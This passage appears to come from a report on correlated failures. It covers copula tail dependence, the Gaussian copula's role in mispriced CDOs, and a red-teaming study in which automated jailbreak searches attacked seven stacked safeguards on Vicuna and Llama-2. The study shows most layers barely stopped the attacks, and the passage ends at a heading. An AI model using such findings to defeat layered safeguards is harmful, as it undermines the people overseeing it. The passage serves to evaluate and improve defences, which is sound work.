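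Analysts who care only about rare joint misses can use the simpler Clayton copula. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil studied pairs of t-distributed values that both fall below a threshold. As the threshold falls, the copula of these pairs approaches a limit that the Clayton copula approximates well. A Clayton copula with θ = 0.5 has a λ of 0.25, about the same as the t copula in the table.

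### Dependence that fades slowly

Rare failures can be dependent even when λ is zero, a point that *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* makes about variables in general. In the table, two layers with a Gaussian copula and miss rates of 0.1% fail together 54 times as often as independent layers would. The conditional miss rate falls from 32% to 13% to 5.4% as the layers get stricter, but it reaches 1% only when each layer misses about one harmful prompt in 100,000. If the correlation were 0.9 and each layer missed only 0.1%, the second layer would miss 44% of what got past the first. That is a higher share than for the t copula in the table, even though the t copula has a λ of 0.25 and the Gaussian copula has a λ of zero.

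Ledford and Tawn (1996), in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*, introduced a coefficient for this kind of dependence, called η (eta). They assumed that when both miss rates equal a small p, the joint miss rate behaves like

C(p, p) ≈ L(p) × p^(1/η)

where L(p) changes more slowly than any power of p. The coefficient lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 whenever λ is positive and one-half if the variables are independent. Values between one-half and 1 usually mean that the variables have a positive association that disappears in the limit, while values below one-half mean a negative association.

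For the Gaussian copula, η = (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.5 this gives η = 0.75, so the joint miss rate falls roughly like p^(4/3). The practical effect is easiest to see by cutting both layers' miss rates tenfold. Ignoring the slow factor L(p), the joint miss rate then falls by a factor of 10^(1/η):

| Type of dependence | η | Reduction in the joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.5 | 100-fold |
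| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | 0.75 | about 22-fold |
| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.9 | 0.95 | about 11-fold |
| Any copula with positive λ | 1 | 10-fold |

At ρ = 0.5, the exact Gaussian joint miss rate falls a little faster than this approximation suggests. It drops 25-fold when each safeguard's miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, and 24-fold when each falls from 1% to 0.1%. At a correlation of 0.9, stricter thresholds would help a developer almost as little as they would under true tail dependence.

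Coles, Heffernan and Tawn (1999), in *Dependence Measures for Extreme Value Analyses*, described extreme dependence with two numbers, χ (chi) and χ̄ (chi-bar). They are usually defined for high values, but the same definitions work for low scores. In the limit, χ is the same as λ. The second measure can be calculated at any miss rate from

χ̄(p) = 2 ln p / ln C(p, p) − 1

and its limit is 2η − 1. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero for independent variables. For the Gaussian copula, the limit of χ̄ is simply ρ.

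Analysts read the two together. If χ is positive, χ̄ equals 1 and χ gives the strength of the dependence. If χ is zero, χ̄ gives the strength of the fading dependence. Two Gaussian copulas with correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 both have a χ of zero, but their χ̄ values of 0.1 and 0.9 show that they would behave very differently in practice.

Assuming the wrong kind of dependence can make a risk estimate too high or too low. Ferreira warns that models which assume tail dependence overestimate the risk when λ is zero. Suppose a developer measures a conditional miss rate of 32% when each safeguard misses 10% of the time, and assumes it stays the same when each misses 0.1%. If the safeguards actually follow the Gaussian copula, the predicted joint miss rate of 0.032% will be about six times too high. A developer who assumes a Gaussian copula when the t copula is correct will make a similar but more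 dangerous error by underestimating the joint miss rate.

### Can these measures be used for AI safeguards?

Applying copulas to AI risk is a recent idea. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using them to model how failures in different parts of a workflow are related. The paper names the Gaussian, t, Clayton and Gumbel families and demonstrates the method on an imaginary logistics business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Perrier assumes that AI usually improves each of these stages but adds a small chance of an extreme failure, about 2% in the examples.

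In the simulation, using AI for all three stages cuts the chance that the total cost or time exceeds 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50.5 to 63.1. The simulation uses a Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence, so the worse extremes come mainly from the failures that Perrier added to the individual stages. A t copula could also represent how those failures tend to happen together. The paper doesn't cover safeguards, and its inputs are assumptions, so it shows how to build such a model but not which copula suits AI systems. Researchers have since begun fitting copulas to the errors of AI models.

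Many safeguards return only yes or no, whereas prices and losses in finance vary almost continuously. Testing two such safeguards as deployed gives only one value of their copula, C(p₁, p₂), and infinitely many copulas share that value. The tests can therefore measure the joint miss rate but cannot determine λ, η or the correct family of copulas. A judge that can also answer "review" adds one more threshold, which still leaves most of the copula unknown.

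Coarse scores cause a related problem. If a language model rates prompts from 1 to 10, many prompts get the same score, with no natural order among them. *chi*, Heffernan, Stephenson and Southworth's manual page for a program that calculates χ and χ̄, warns that the program ranks tied values in the order they appear. Shuffling the rows of a data file could therefore change the result. Developers can avoid this by recording the underlying probability or activation value before the system rounds it or turns it into a decision.

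The limit is also hard to interpret. With a fixed classifier, developers can push the miss rate towards zero only by blocking more prompts, and they would stop long before the classifier refused most harmless requests. They can also lower the miss rate by retraining the classifier, but the new version ranks prompts differently and so may have a different copula. The old version's λ is then not a reliable guide to the new one's.

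For a deployed stack, the conditional miss rate at the actual thresholds is more useful than its limit. OpenTURNS's *Tail dependence coefficients*, a guide to a statistics library, notes that the function whose limit is λ also describes dependence at less extreme levels. The measures can be far from their limits even when failures are rare. At miss rates of 0.1%, χ̄ is 0.41 for the Gaussian copula in the earlier table, compared with a limit of 0.5, and 0.68 for the t copula, compared with a limit of 1. For some artificial copulas, the limit does not exist. In one, the conditional rate keeps moving between two-thirds and 1, however extreme the values become.

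A small group of unusual prompts can also make dependence reappear after it seems to have faded. Suppose both safeguards rate 0.05% of harmful prompts as completely innocent, perhaps because those prompts use a code that neither can decode. Suppose also that the safeguards are independent on all other harmful prompts.

| Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent | Conditional miss rate |
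|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04% | 1% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 0.059% | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.050% | 0.0001% | 50% |

The safeguards look almost independent at miss rates of 10%, but at 0.1% they fail together 500 times as often as they would if they were independent. This is because the coded prompts make up half of each safeguard's misses at that rate and nearly all of the joint misses. A copula that fitted the results at 10% well could fail to predict these joint failures at 0.1%.

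## How did misjudged dependence lead finance to underestimate its losses?

Before the 2007–08 financial crisis, banks and credit rating agencies used the Gaussian copula to estimate how often many borrowers would default together. They relied on these estimates to turn risky loans into securities that investors treated as almost perfectly safe. Many of the securities then collapsed in value, partly because of mistakes about dependence, but also because of poor data, falling house prices and bad incentives.

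### How pooling makes risky loans look safe

A bank can sell its mortgages to a separate legal entity, which raises the money by selling securities to investors. The entity divides the securities into ranked classes called tranches. When borrowers default, investors in the junior tranche take the first losses, those in the mezzanine tranche take the next, and those in the senior tranche lose money only if many loans default. This structure is a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO.

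*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The junior tranche pays out only if both bonds pay, while the senior tranche pays out unless both default. The senior tranche fails 1% of the time if the defaults are independent, but 10% of the time if the bonds always default together. With three independent bonds, the safest of three tranches fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the riskiest 27.1%, so two of the three tranches are safer than any of the bonds.

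The senior tranche in the two-bond example resembles a stack of two safeguards. Each default corresponds to a miss, and the correlation between defaults corresponds to φ. Real CDOs fit the comparison less closely because they often hold a hundred or more loans, and senior investors start to lose money once losses pass a threshold, well before every loan has defaulted.

Investors relied on rating agencies to judge how likely such losses were. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to C. About 60% of these securities worldwide were rated AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues.

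### Li's method

According to *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek built what seems to have been the first Gaussian copula model in finance between 1987 and 1991. He had almost no data on how the values of different companies move together, so he used the familiar normal distribution. In the usual version of the model, each company's value depends partly on a factor that all companies share, such as the state of the economy, and partly on chance events that affect only that company. The company defaults if its value falls too low.

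For a very large pool of similar loans, each with default probability p and a correlation of ρ between any two borrowers' asset values, Vasicek found a short formula. The probability that more than a share x of the loans default is

Φ([Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ) Φ⁻¹(x)] / √ρ)

where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. Raising ρ leaves the average number of defaults unchanged but makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

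Vasicek's model covered a single period and ignored when in that period a company defaulted. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, removed this limitation with ideas from actuarial science, which treats a person's remaining lifetime as a random variable. The method has five steps:

1. For each company i, define Tᵢ as the time until it defaults.
2. Estimate Fᵢ(t), the probability that the company defaults by time t. Li took this from the extra interest that investors demand on the company's bonds, together with an assumption about how much creditors recover after a default.
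3. Join the separate distributions with a Gaussian copula, so that the probability that every company i defaults by its own date tᵢ is Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(F₁(t₁)), …, Φ⁻¹(Fₙ(tₙ))).
4. Set the copula's correlations equal to the correlations between the values of the companies' assets.
5. Draw correlated normal values Y₁, …, Yₙ, convert each into a default time with Tᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(Yᵢ)), and work out what the contract pays. Repeat this many thousands of times and average the results.

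In one of Li's examples, a contract pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. Each company defaults at a constant rate of 10% a year. The contract is worth 58 cents if the defaults are independent but only 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated. Each company's default curve is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from dependence.

Li's paper derives each borrower's default curve from market prices but takes the correlations from CreditMetrics, a risk system that J.P. Morgan released in 1997. CreditMetrics already used a Gaussian copula without calling it one. Li's paper also describes other copulas. Banks later simplified the method by assuming the same correlation for every pair of borrowers in a pool, so they used one correlation for a pool of 125 companies instead of 7,750.

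### One pool, several correlations

In 2003–04, J.P. Morgan and other banks created markets in standard tranches based on fixed lists of companies. Traders could then use the model to find the correlation at which its price for a tranche matched the market price. Correlation is a property of the companies in the pool, so every tranche should have implied the same value, but the safest tranches implied a higher correlation than the mezzanine ones. Traders called this pattern the correlation skew.

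A higher correlation makes very heavy losses more likely, so the skew meant investors were charging more to insure the safest tranches than a Gaussian copula fitted to the mezzanine tranches implied. Tail dependence would produce this pattern, but so could the extra payment investors demand for bearing losses that arrive in a recession, when they can least afford them.

The mezzanine tranches caused a further problem because a single market price could match two correlations, or none. As correlation rises, the junior tranche gains value because few or no defaults become more likely, while the senior tranche loses value because mass default also becomes more likely. The mezzanine tranche's value can move either way. In a simulation by Coval and colleagues, it falls until the correlation reaches 0.8 and then rises.

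A team at J.P. Morgan solved this with a method called base correlation. In one of these markets, the tranches covered losses of 0–3%, 3–6%, 6–9%, 9–12% and 12–22% of the pool. The team used these tranches' prices to work out what tranches covering 0–3%, 0–6%, 0–9%, 0–12% and 0–22% would cost, then found the correlation each price implied. All five start from the first loss, so each behaves more like a junior tranche, whose value moves in one direction as correlation rises.

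Base correlation reproduced market prices exactly, but only by assigning several correlations to the same group of companies. If the Gaussian copula had been right, one correlation would have been enough. A modeller interviewed for *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) called the method "an elaborate interpolation". Its close fit was therefore little reason to trust it for securities without a market price.

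In May 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to "junk", the grades below BBB. Hedge funds had sold insurance on junior tranches and bought it on mezzanine ones, in proportions meant to make gains and losses cancel out. After the downgrades, the prices of the two kinds of tranche moved in ways the funds had not expected, and the funds lost money on both. On some days the model could not reproduce the market prices at any correlation. This happened more often in 2007–08, when insurance on the safest tranches cost more than the model's price, whatever correlation was used.

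Even so, banks kept the model. They stopped assuming that creditors always recover 40% of what a defaulting company owes and let recoveries fall in bad times, which made the model fit again on most days. Li (2023), in *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling*, still described the single-correlation Gaussian copula and the base-correlation method as current market practice.

### A warning before the crisis

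Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann had already warned in a 1998 report about relying on correlation and about the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence. Embrechts presented the work at Columbia University in March 1999. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) recall that Li told Embrechts during the coffee break that he wanted to apply copulas to new products such as CDOs.

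An earlier warning, unrelated to copulas, came from the economist Joseph Stiglitz. In 1992 he wrote that banks had shown ignorance of "the importance of correlation" and of the possibility that prices might fall. He also asked whether lenders were selling on more loans because they had become less concerned about checking borrowers.

### Securities built from other securities

Mezzanine tranches were hard to sell because they were too risky for many investors and not risky enough for hedge funds. Banks therefore pooled mezzanine tranches from many CDOs and divided the pool into new tranches. The resulting security, called a CDO-squared, was extremely sensitive to small errors.

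In the three-bond example, the middle tranche fails if at least two bonds default, which happens 2.8% of the time when each bond independently has a 10% chance of default. Suppose a bank pools three such middle tranches from separate sets of bonds and creates a new senior tranche that fails only if all three fail. If all the bonds are independent, the new tranche fails 0.0022% of the time. If the true default rate is 15% and the bonds are still independent, the middle tranches fail 6.1% of the time, about twice the estimate, and the new senior tranche fails about ten times as often as estimated. Misjudging dependence can cause a much larger error. If the three sets contained the same bonds, the middle tranches would always fail together, and the new senior tranche would fail 2.8% of the time even at the original default rate, more than a thousand times the estimate.

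Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic case with 40 CDOs, each holding 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, and investors recovered half the face value of any bond that defaulted. The correlation was 0.20 between bonds in the same CDO and zero between bonds in different CDOs. In each CDO, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, the mezzanine tranche absorbed the next 6%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. A CDO-squared pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided its losses among junior, mezzanine and senior tranches at the same percentages.

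Coval and colleagues report that the mezzanine tranche of an ordinary CDO has a 2.07% chance of default, so it is rated BBB−. The mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared has a close to zero chance of default, so it is rated AAA. Coval and colleagues then changed one assumption at a time. The table omits the plus and minus signs from the ratings.

| Tranche | Baseline | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default rate 7.5% | Default rate 10% | Default rate 12.5% |
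|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared mezzanine | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| CDO-squared senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

If the default rate rose from 5% to 7.5%, the bonds would stay in the BB range, but the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared would fall from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche would lose half of its expected value. The senior tranche of an ordinary CDO would also be downgraded, but its expected payout would fall by only 0.01% if the default rate doubled. The baseline risks look low for the standard model with a correlation of 0.20, so the pattern of changes is more reliable than the exact figures.

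The simulation also makes the CDO-squared look too safe because it treats the 40 pools as unrelated. Actual mortgage pools overlapped in the regions and years of their loans. Many mortgage-backed securities were themselves tranches of mortgage pools, so a CDO that held them was in effect a CDO-squared. According to the rating agency Moody's, CDOs that held other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total value of securitizations in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Checking such a CDO was hardly practical, since Donnelly and Embrechts note that 150 tranches with 150 bonds each would require an investor to model 22,500 bonds and read about as many pages of contracts.

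### How wrong were the ratings?

The rating agency Fitch estimated from past data that an AAA corporate bond had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years. The agencies rated CDO tranches on the same scale, so investors could reasonably have expected them to be similarly safe. But in 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of all tranches of CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans, including 14% of those it had originally rated AAA, according to a 2008 Bank for International Settlements report cited by Coval and colleagues. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that 27 of 30 AAA tranches that the bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 were downgraded to junk.

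These percentages measure downgrades, so they don't show how many AAA tranches failed to pay. Market prices suggest that investors expected huge losses on the securities underlying those tranches. An index of 20 mortgage-backed securities, all originally rated BBB, fell from as high as 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

The agencies had rated these CDOs in two stages, as MacKenzie and Spears describe. One team rated the mortgage-backed securities, and another took those ratings as given when it rated the CDO that held the securities. The CDO team had little data on how mortgage-backed securities default together, so it adapted the figures it used for companies. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of loan, the same as it assumed between two companies in one industry.

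That choice overlooked the effect of pooling. One company may fail because of a bad product or a dishonest manager, but a large pool of mortgages averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers. Its losses therefore depend mainly on conditions that affect all of them, such as house prices and unemployment. Mezzanine tranches from different mortgage pools were likely to fail in the same circumstances, so combining them removed little of the remaining risk.

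### How one error reached many institutions

By the end of 2004, all three major rating agencies had built the Gaussian copula into their methods. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its rating program, so the creator of a CDO could check in advance whether a planned mix of securities would earn the desired rating. In 2009, MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs what correlation model it had used and got a blank stare, as the firm had no correlation model of its own.

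Buyers often relied on ratings too, and regulators encouraged them to do so. A bank needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade securities (those rated BBB− or better). A mistake in the rating models therefore affected which securities banks created, how much investors paid for them and how much capital holders kept against losses.

Access to the programs also let CDO creators look for the models' weak points. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used software to find the highest-yielding pools that would still produce large AAA tranches. A high yield usually means investors consider a security risky. Such a search favours the securities whose risk the rating model understates most, so the model could be less accurate for the CDOs that banks built than for a random selection of loans.

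Trading desks had a different reason to use the same model. Under accounting rules, a trader could immediately count the expected profit from a ten-year deal, and receive a bonus on it, only if accountants accepted the valuation, and in practice accountants wanted the market-standard model. Each month a service called Totem collected prices for a set of hypothetical CDOs from many banks and told each bank how close its prices were to the average. A good match reassured the bank's accountants, but it was weak evidence that the prices were right, because most banks used the same model with similar inputs. Even J.P. Morgan adopted base correlation for its own valuations only after other banks had done so.

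When the ratings failed, institutions around the world lost money at the same time. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) lists write-downs of about $520 billion, including $209 billion at North American banks, $171 billion at European banks, $116 billion at insurers and asset managers, and $24 billion at banks in Asia and emerging markets.

### Did the formula cause the crisis?

In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) calls Li's formula "instrumental" in the losses and argues that users largely ignored warnings about its limits because it was making them so much money. Donnelly and Embrechts accept that the Gaussian copula was too simple for the job, but they blame those who misused it and the markets that allowed such opaque products, rather than mathematics. They also argue that the flaws were publicly known, citing academic papers and a front-page *Wall Street Journal* article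 that followed the losses of May 2005.

MacKenzie and Spears's interviews support the claim that practitioners knew about the Gaussian copula's weaknesses. Before the crisis, they spoke to eight modellers, five of whom gave an opinion of the copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, the most junior, praised its speed and flexibility but said that it underestimated extreme events. This is a small group, but hindsight cannot have influenced their answers. The modellers kept using the copula because their banks' accounting, risk control and bonuses depended on it. One explained that a trader with a better model could lose money for years while everyone else still set prices with the old one.

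MacKenzie and Spears also distinguish the copula's use for CDOs of corporate debt from its use for mortgage CDOs. Trading desks that dealt in corporate CDOs lost around a billion dollars, which a large bank could survive. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at the Swiss bank UBS. The rating agencies mostly rated those products with simpler one-period models like Vasicek's, and had only partly moved to Li's version by the time of the crisis. MacKenzie and Spears consider three other factors far more important than that move: the agencies divided the rating work between two teams, estimated default rates from good years, and treated mortgage securities as if they were companies.

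Donnelly and Embrechts believe that many companies would have avoided AAA tranches if they had tested the prices with copulas such as the t or Clayton. Vasicek's formula and its equivalent for the t copula give a rough idea of how much the choice of copula mattered, for example for a senior tranche that loses money only if more than 20% of the loans in a very large pool default.

| Assumptions | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
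|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, default rate 5%, correlation 0.1 | 0.37% |
| Correlation raised to 0.3 | 4.3% |
| t copula with four degrees of freedom instead | 5.4% |
| Default rate raised to 10% | 6.3% |
| Default rate of 10% and correlation of 0.3 | 15% |

Changing the copula has about as much effect here as tripling the correlation or doubling the default rate. The Gaussian formula alone could therefore cause a serious underestimate, as Donnelly and Embrechts suggest. But an analyst who used the t copula with a default rate from good years would still have underestimated the risk.

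Subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit, became common only in the 1990s, so the data on them covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one mild recession. Fitch's model assumed that prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year. The investor Robert Rodriguez reported that, on a call in March 2007, Fitch said its models would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, and that the damage might reach AAA tranches. House prices were the shared cause that linked the loans. When prices fell, many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth, and defaults rose across pools that the models had treated as largely separate.

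Incentives help explain why so few people corrected these assumptions. The sellers of the securities paid for the ratings, and in 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products. An analyst at one agency wrote in an internal email that the agency's model missed half of a deal's risk, and that it would rate a deal even if it were "structured by cows". Yet a committee of the Bank for International Settlements had concluded in 2005 that the conflict of interest was no worse for these products than for ordinary bonds, because agencies had reputations to protect.

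Financial firms kept large holdings of mortgage securities, which suggests that many of them believed the ratings. If bankers had simply been selling securities that they knew to be bad, their own firms should have held few of them. The Money Illusion's *Mistakes were made* quotes a calculation by the economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen of what lenders would have lost if they had kept 5% of the risk of all the subprime loans of 2006 and 2007, as a later US law requires for such loans. Lenders would have lost about $14 billion in total, and at least eight firms each lost more than that on mortgages. However, an employee paid by annual bonus could still profit from a deal that later ruined the firm.

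## How often do stacked safeguards fail together under attack?

AI developers can measure how often safeguards fail together by attacking them and recording which attacks succeed. The rating agencies had little equivalent data on mortgage securities defaulting together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards in what seems to be the first measurement of joint failure in such a stack. Testing the safeguards one at a time made the stack look safer than it was, even after allowing for the overlap between their failures.

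### Seven safeguards and two models

The safeguards protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, which is the same size and age but refuses far more readily. They used 100 harmful behaviours from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Each behaviour is a goal, such as getting the model to write a fraudulent message, that many different prompts might achieve.

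For each behaviour, an automated search reworded the request in fluent prose to find a version that would bypass the safeguard and get the model to comply. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times against each safeguard and three times against the unprotected model. An AI grader then judged whether the final response was harmful. In the table, attack success is the share of 300 attempts on Vicuna that produced a harmful response. The last column shows the share of 100 harmless prompts that received no answer.

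| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | A separate language model labels text as safe or unsafe | 3% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Alters several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the responses | 65% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Mid-layer probe | Reads the model's internal state about halfway through | 73% | 26% |
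| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual statistics | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the internal state at an earlier point | 75% | 15% |
| Priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 39% |
| None | | 74% | 8% |

Only the guard model made a large difference. The aggregator lowered attack success by nine percentage points, and the other five safeguards had no effect beyond the margin of error. These safeguards did poorly partly because the attack was strong. Vicuna by itself complied with only 7% of the requests when they were plainly worded. Alotaibi and Ahmed had also set the filters and probes to block only about 1% of ordinary instructions, and settings that blocked more of them might have stopped more attacks.

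An earlier version of the study, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), reported very different figures, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for every pair of layers it could measure. Yang still quotes that range. The searches in that version shared random numbers, so two safeguards that did nothing could face exactly the same search and appear to fail together. The current version gives each search its own random numbers and adds a control without safeguards.

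### Three ways to measure joint failure

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to write a fraudulent message to a bank's customers. One prompt gets past the likelihood filter but not the guard model, and another gets past the guard model but not the filter. Whether this counts as the safeguards failing together depends on what researchers measure.

Evaluators could measure behaviour overlap by attacking each safeguard separately and comparing the lists of behaviours that the attacks achieved. If writing a fraudulent message is on both lists, it counts as a shared failure, even if no single prompt defeated both safeguards.

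Researchers could measure prompt overlap by sending the same prompts to both safeguards and counting those that get past both. A prompt that gets past only one safeguard is not a shared failure. The formula for two layers with correlated misses describes this overlap, because both layers of a working stack judge the same input.

Finally, they could attack the assembled stack and record how often they succeed. The attacker now needs a third prompt that gets past both safeguards at once. If no such prompt exists, the behaviour overlap wrongly suggested that the safeguards could fail together. If one does exist, the lack of prompt overlap was misleading, because the attacker had not yet looked for such a prompt.

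Alotaibi and Ahmed's data give three joint failure rates for the two probes, depending on what is measured. Separate attacks on each probe achieved 67% of the behaviours past both. When both probes received the same 800 prompts, about 71% of the prompts produced a harmful response that got past both. An attack on the assembled pair succeeded 75% of the time. These rates are fairly close because neither probe stopped many attacks, and they can differ much more when the safeguards work.

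### A control run with no safeguard

Some behaviours are easier to elicit than others, so separate attacks will often succeed on the same ones even if the safeguards have nothing in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this effect by comparing the three attack runs on unprotected Vicuna with each other. The three pairs of runs had φ values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with an average of 0.620. These runs had no safeguard, so the overlap came from the behaviours, the model, the attack and the grader.

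A φ of 0.62 is high. If two attacks each succeed on 74 of 100 behaviours, both would succeed on about 55 of them if the attacks were independent, compared with about 67 at φ = 0.62.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, φ for behaviour overlap ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. No pair clearly exceeded the control, whose φ was 0.620. Ten pairs were below that value, and the highest pair, the two probes, was only 0.026 above it, while the control's own three values differed by as much as 0.094. The pairs' φ values are therefore not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, although they would look like it without the control.

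This result does not show that the safeguards were independent, because independent safeguards would have a φ near zero. The control helps explain the overlap in failures, but an attacker benefits from that overlap whatever its cause. The comparison could also have missed a modest shared weakness, since the 95% interval for a pair in a single run was typically 0.34 wide. Most of these safeguards barely affected the attack, so comparing two of them was much like comparing two runs against the unprotected model, which would be expected to give a φ near 0.62. The result is therefore weak evidence about pairs of safeguards that work.

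Alotaibi and Ahmed also estimated how much of the overlap came from input difficulty. They measured difficulty by each behaviour's success rate against the unprotected model. Holding that rate constant reduced the average φ of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the overlap. The estimate was 83% with a statistical model that gave each behaviour its own difficulty score.

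On Llama-2, holding difficulty constant lowered the average φ only from 0.285 to 0.187, a reduction of 34%. This could mean that the safeguards shared more weaknesses on Llama-2, but the evidence is weak. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviours, and the control's three values ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. Three runs with so few successes also measure difficulty only crudely, so some of the effect of difficulty would remain in the 0.187. The share due to difficulty therefore varies with the model and the attack, and the 71% figure is not a general rule.

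With two runs, the control was 0.658 on Vicuna and 0.504 on Llama-2, and no pair exceeded it on either model. Adding a third run put five pairs above the average on Vicuna and eight on Llama-2, though none by a convincing margin.

### When every safeguard sees the same prompt

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one run of all eight searches, including the search against the unprotected model, and sent every prompt to every safeguard. Neither the likelihood filter, which reads text, nor the early-layer probe, which reads internal states, blocked a single prompt, so the user would have received Vicuna's own answer every time. As a result, the two safeguards had a φ of exactly 1 with each other, and each also had a φ of 1 with no safeguard at all. Their φ is therefore not evidence that they have identical blind spots.

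The token-anomaly filter blocked seven of the 800 prompts and the mid-layer probe blocked 30, so they too were almost the same as having no safeguard. The guard model blocked 786. For most pairs, Alotaibi and Ahmed could predict φ to within 0.04 just from how closely each safeguard's results matched the unprotected model's. A high φ between two safeguards may therefore mean only that one or both block almost nothing.

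The number of prompts a safeguard blocks is not a reliable measure of how much its failures overlap with the model's. On Llama-2, the mid-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the model would have resisted nearly all of them anyway, so the probe's results had a φ of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded without it, and its φ with the unprotected model was 0.520.

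Refusal counts are misleading for the same reason. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated a guard's refusals from those of the model behind it. The guard produced none of the refusals when the harmful request was in an image, because it could read only text. It produced 41–45% when it read the disguised text that an attacker would send, and 99% when the testers let it read the undisguised request, which no real guard would see. In another test, a system with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 harmful images and looked nearly as safe as one with a guard that could read images, but the text-only guard blocked none of them.

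### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled the full stack, a six-layer version without the guard model, and four pairs. They attacked each combination as a whole and compared the results with predictions from separate tests of its layers. In the table, "product" is the product of the layers' separate attack success rates, which assumes that the layers fail independently. "Intersection" is the share of behaviours for which separate attacks got past every layer in the combination.

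| Stack on Vicuna | Product | Intersection | Assembled stack | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Mid-layer probe and priming prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |

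The six-layer stack is the most informative case. The guard model stops so many attacks that nearly any method would predict a low rate for the full stack. Without it, the six separate success rates multiply to

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.72 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

but the attack succeeded 57% of the time, about four times as often. Correlation is only part of the reason. Each success rate already includes the model's own resistance, since an attack that gets past a safeguard still fails if the model refuses. Multiplying the rates counts that resistance six times. By this method, six safeguards that did nothing at all would seem to cut attack success from 74% to 16%.

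The intersection avoids this mistake because it uses the actual list of behaviours for each layer, so it accounts for any overlap between the lists. Its estimate of 47% was much closer but still ten points too low. It was also seven to nine points too low for all four pairs, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these five gaps. On Llama-2, it predicted that the attack would succeed against the six-layer stack 1.3% of the time, but the actual rate was 6.3%.

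Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between the layers, but luck in the search could explain much of the difference. A behaviour counts towards the intersection only if a separate search succeeds against every layer, whereas an attacker facing the assembled stack needs only one search to succeed. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna each succeeded on 74% of behaviours, but only about 67% of behaviours were broken in both runs. That seven-point gap is as large as some of the gaps for the pairs, even though there were no safeguards to interact. The effect should be larger with six layers, because the intersection then requires six successful searches.

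Whatever the cause, developers who intersect separate test results will tend to overestimate how much protection their stack gives. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack did better than its strongest layer, cutting the attack success rate from 65% to 57%, but this was less than half the improvement that the intersection had suggested.

### The cost in false refusals

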